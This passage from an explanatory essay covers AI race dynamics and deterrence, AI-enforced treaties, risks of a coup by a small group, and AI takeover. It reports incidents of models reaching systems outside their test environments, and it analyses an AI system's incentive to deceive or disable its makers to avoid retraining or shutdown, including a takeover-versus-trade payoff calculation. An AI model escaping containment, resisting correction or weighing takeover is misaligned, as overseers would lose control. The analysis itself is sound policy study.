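Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue something similar about society as a whole in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Running a war is among the most open-ended tasks. If they are right, followers would have years to catch up or negotiate. Their argument applies less well to AI research and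 hacking.

### Attacking before the lead becomes decisive

The belief that the first superintelligence will decide everything could cause a war even if it is false. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that advocates of an American race to superintelligence make: that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage, and that rival states know this. If so, a rival has good reason to attack before the United States finishes. It might consider a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, perhaps a cyberattack, less dangerous than permanent subjection.

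Better security would not remove the problem. The leader gains little by racing if rivals can steal its work, but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack. In Katzke and Futerman's view, the leader is safe only if its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean, do not know how close it is, or expect to win the race themselves.

Pruet and colleagues show that whether a state that is behind in AI has reason to attack depends on how AI progresses. If AI improves gradually as countries spend more on it, the state would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If abilities jump suddenly, an attack may harm the state less than the future it is trying to prevent. This is another case of the commitment problem, but here the state has to decide before it knows which kind of progress it faces, so it may attack to prevent a jump that would never have happened.

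In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, seek to turn this danger into a deterrent. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that makes a bid for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage it. The rivals could begin by spying and secretly spoiling training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies, and as a last resort bomb data centres. To keep this arrangement stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities. The threat of sabotage would let states that had fallen behind bargain before the lead became decisive, while their bargaining position was strongest.

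Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur has to strike first, relying on its own estimate of how close the rival is. Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state counting chips and data centres could miss a leap that came from better algorithms. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because of its energy use, supply chains and staff. Both points may be right, since a rival could know where a project was without knowing how far it had got.

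### Mutual restraint

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to build superintelligence, and that the agreement could hold because each state would prefer that nobody raced. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their printed table appears to swap these last two numbers, but their argument only works in this order. With these payoffs, a state gains by racing only if it expects its rival to race.

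If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). A state should therefore hold back if p is above one in nine. Even unreliable inspections could provide that much confidence. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. In the following examples, mutual restraint is still worth 10 and a race is still worth 1.

| Value of racing alone | Value of holding back while the rival races | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
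|--|--|--|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −50 | 86% |
| 11 | 0 | No amount is enough |

If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, the third row seems more realistic than the first, because the state that held back could lose its independence. The last row describes a government that thinks it can control superintelligence and would rather win than have both sides hold back. Katzke and Futerman describe how a government might decide to race because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not.

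Inspections also have to prove that a state is complying without exposing its other military secrets. This is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, partly because it would need the largest data centres. But the companies most likely to build superintelligence also use such data centres for their commercial models. Inspectors would have to distinguish a training run for superintelligence from one for a commercial model, which is much harder than counting missiles.

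### Treaties that AI enforces

AI might also ease the commitment problem by letting governments make promises that nobody would believe today. MacAskill suggests that two countries could train all their military and police AI to obey a treaty between them. If one country later became much stronger, its own army would refuse to break the treaty. Both might prefer this to war.

The countries would have to sign while each could still harm the other by refusing. Each would also need to check the actual goals of the other's AI systems, which nobody can yet do reliably, and to be sure that the other had no hidden army that wasn't built to follow the treaty. MacAskill accepts that this depends on future progress in understanding how AI models work internally.

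The wording of a treaty enforced by AI would matter more than in an ordinary one. The English and Māori texts of the Treaty of Waitangi differed on sovereignty, and an army that strictly enforced either text would have settled the dispute in one side's favour. MacAskill notes that treaties enforced by AI need not last for ever, so the parties could give them an end date.

### A small group against everyone else

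Rulers have always needed help from people who could refuse to give it. Even a dictator needs soldiers to put down revolts and workers to pay for the soldiers. If AI could do both jobs, citizens would lose most of the power that comes from being able to refuse.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could win the race to superintelligence and still lose its democracy. The few people in control of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. A project that moved quickly and in secret would also leave little time for public oversight. They suggest that a superintelligence would need principles that overrode its operators' orders, for the same reason we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Citizens would have to insist on this while the government still needed human soldiers.

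In a note, Forethought tentatively argues that the first AGI project might become a world government, and that this possibility is a reason for several democracies to run it together. Forethought does not weigh this reason against other considerations, so it does not conclude that they should. A company's AI would by default obey its chief executive, or a board that the chief executive might outwit. If several governments shared control and one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Because of the same concern, Forethought favours fixing each country's share of the votes in advance. Otherwise, a country could gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, for example by creating digital citizens.

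This plan protects the members better than it protects everyone else. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would remove one of the few threats outsiders have. Forethought favours giving outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Without some means of enforcement, these assurances would be another promise from a side that expects to become much stronger.

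### AI systems against humans

In his essay on the conquistadors, Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system could take over the world with only a modest advantage. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers somehow ending up as the real rulers. This might require no new physical weapons, just better software for flying drones, breaking into networks and persuading people. He thinks it could happen even in a world full of other AI systems, if one was somewhat better than the rest.

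The comparison with Cortés works best for alliances. Cities in Mexico helped him because they wanted to defeat their neighbours, and competing companies or governments might give AI systems too much power for the same reason. The comparison works less well for supplies, because the Mexica could not reach the ports that sent Cortés more men, whereas an AI system would start on computers in its opponents' territory, using their electricity. But the system could copy itself far faster than Spain could send ships, and humans might not find all the copies.

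Humans would also have more warning than the Incas did. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside their test environments. The companies disclosed these incidents, so people have a chance to learn from them, but the incidents also show that developers cannot always contain their models.

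One reader of Kokotajlo's essay asked why small, well-armed groups do not take over weak countries more often today, and suggested, among other reasons, that a leading power might punish them. The Mexica had no such protector, but humans might have one if most AI systems remained on their side. The outcome could therefore depend on whether AI systems supported one another or the people they worked for. The conquests make a takeover by a slightly superior AI seem possible, but we cannot infer from them how likely it is.

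Humans and AI systems might instead bargain. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that present law makes this very difficult. If an AI system has aims its makers do not want, they will retrain it or switch it off if they find out. It therefore has a reason to deceive or disable them first, and because they know this, they have a reason to act even sooner. Both sides would be better off leaving each other alone, but neither can trust the other to do so.

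Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI system could then sell its work and keep the proceeds, and courts would enforce its contracts with humans. Each side would have something to lose by attacking the other. This argument does not require AI systems to be conscious or to deserve rights for their own sake.

For example, suppose trade is worth 10 a year to an AI system, while a successful takeover would be worth 300 and a failed one nothing. If a takeover has a 20% chance of success, it is worth 60 on average, so the system does better by trading if it expects to trade and keep its earnings for more than six years. If the system had no legal rights, humans could confiscate its earnings at any time, and a takeover would look better. But if its chance of success rose to 90%, trading would be better only if it expected to continue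 for more than 27 years.

Rights might therefore keep the peace for a while but stop doing so as AI improved. Salib and Goldstein answer that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some work to others. That is true, but an AI system might gain still more by taking the land and energy that humans use. Property rights would also let AI systems grow rich, and human courts could protect people only while someone could enforce the courts' judgments against AI.

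### Attempts to agree terms in advance

By early December 2026, governments and companies had begun to agree some terms for AI, but none that obliged a country to limit its lead.

| Agreement or proposal | Who it covers | What it asks for | What it binds anyone to do |
|--|--|--|--|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Nothing in law |
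| US–China talks, September and November 2026 | The two governments | A hotline for AI incidents and further talks | No published limit on AI |
| Amodei's proposals, November 2026 | Companies building the most advanced AI | Testing, audits and limits on the speed of development | Nothing unless Congress passes a law |
| AGI project modelled on Intelsat | A group of democracies | Joint control, with temporary rules at first | Nothing, since no government has adopted it |

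President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his name for AI) on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. According to Mascellino, the companies agreed to monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check their controls, hire outside auditors and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight. The two-page accord creates no new legal requirements, though it acknowledges that these measures may one day become law. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

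The government has put some pressure on the companies since then. In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump's AI task force had told them to report incidents. In December, the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives 31 December as the date for hiring auditors, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. A company that missed a deadline would risk angering a government whose contracts and permits it may need, but it would not break the law. No foreign government signed the accord, so it gives countries that are behind in AI no promise they could enforce.

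Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants Congress to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. The government could block dangerous training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has already begun working with outside evaluators, but it could reverse that decision.

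Three 90-day waits would take about nine months, longer than China's average lag of seven months. Chinese companies might slow down too, since they learn partly by copying American models, but the United States could not count on it. Amodei therefore combines his plan with limits on chip exports to China and an attempt to coordinate with the country on safety. China would be more likely to agree to coordinate if it did not see the export limits as a plan to keep it permanently behind.

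*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. After an earlier version appeared in September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, pointing out that Amodei's own company was winning the race.

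Amodei welcomed the September decision by the United States and China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could prevent one kind of accidental war. Without it, if an American model broke into a Chinese network during a test, as models have already broken into other systems, China might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. That promise did not appear in any written statement from the talks, and it would not stop either country from building a decisive lead.

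The most ambitious plan for terms in advance is based on Intelsat, which the United States and a group of mainly Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as proof that countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill proposes a similar project for AGI. A small group of democracies would found it, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, and nobody could train the most advanced AI outside it. The first rules would be temporary, so that the members could negotiate permanent ones later, when they would know more and have AI to help them.

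Intelsat's members successfully renegotiated their voting shares. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped each member at 40%. The United States was far ahead in satellites, but it needed other countries to build ground stations and connect them to their telephone networks. The members of an AGI project could count on similar concessions only if the United States still needed their chips, factories or customers when the temporary rules expired.
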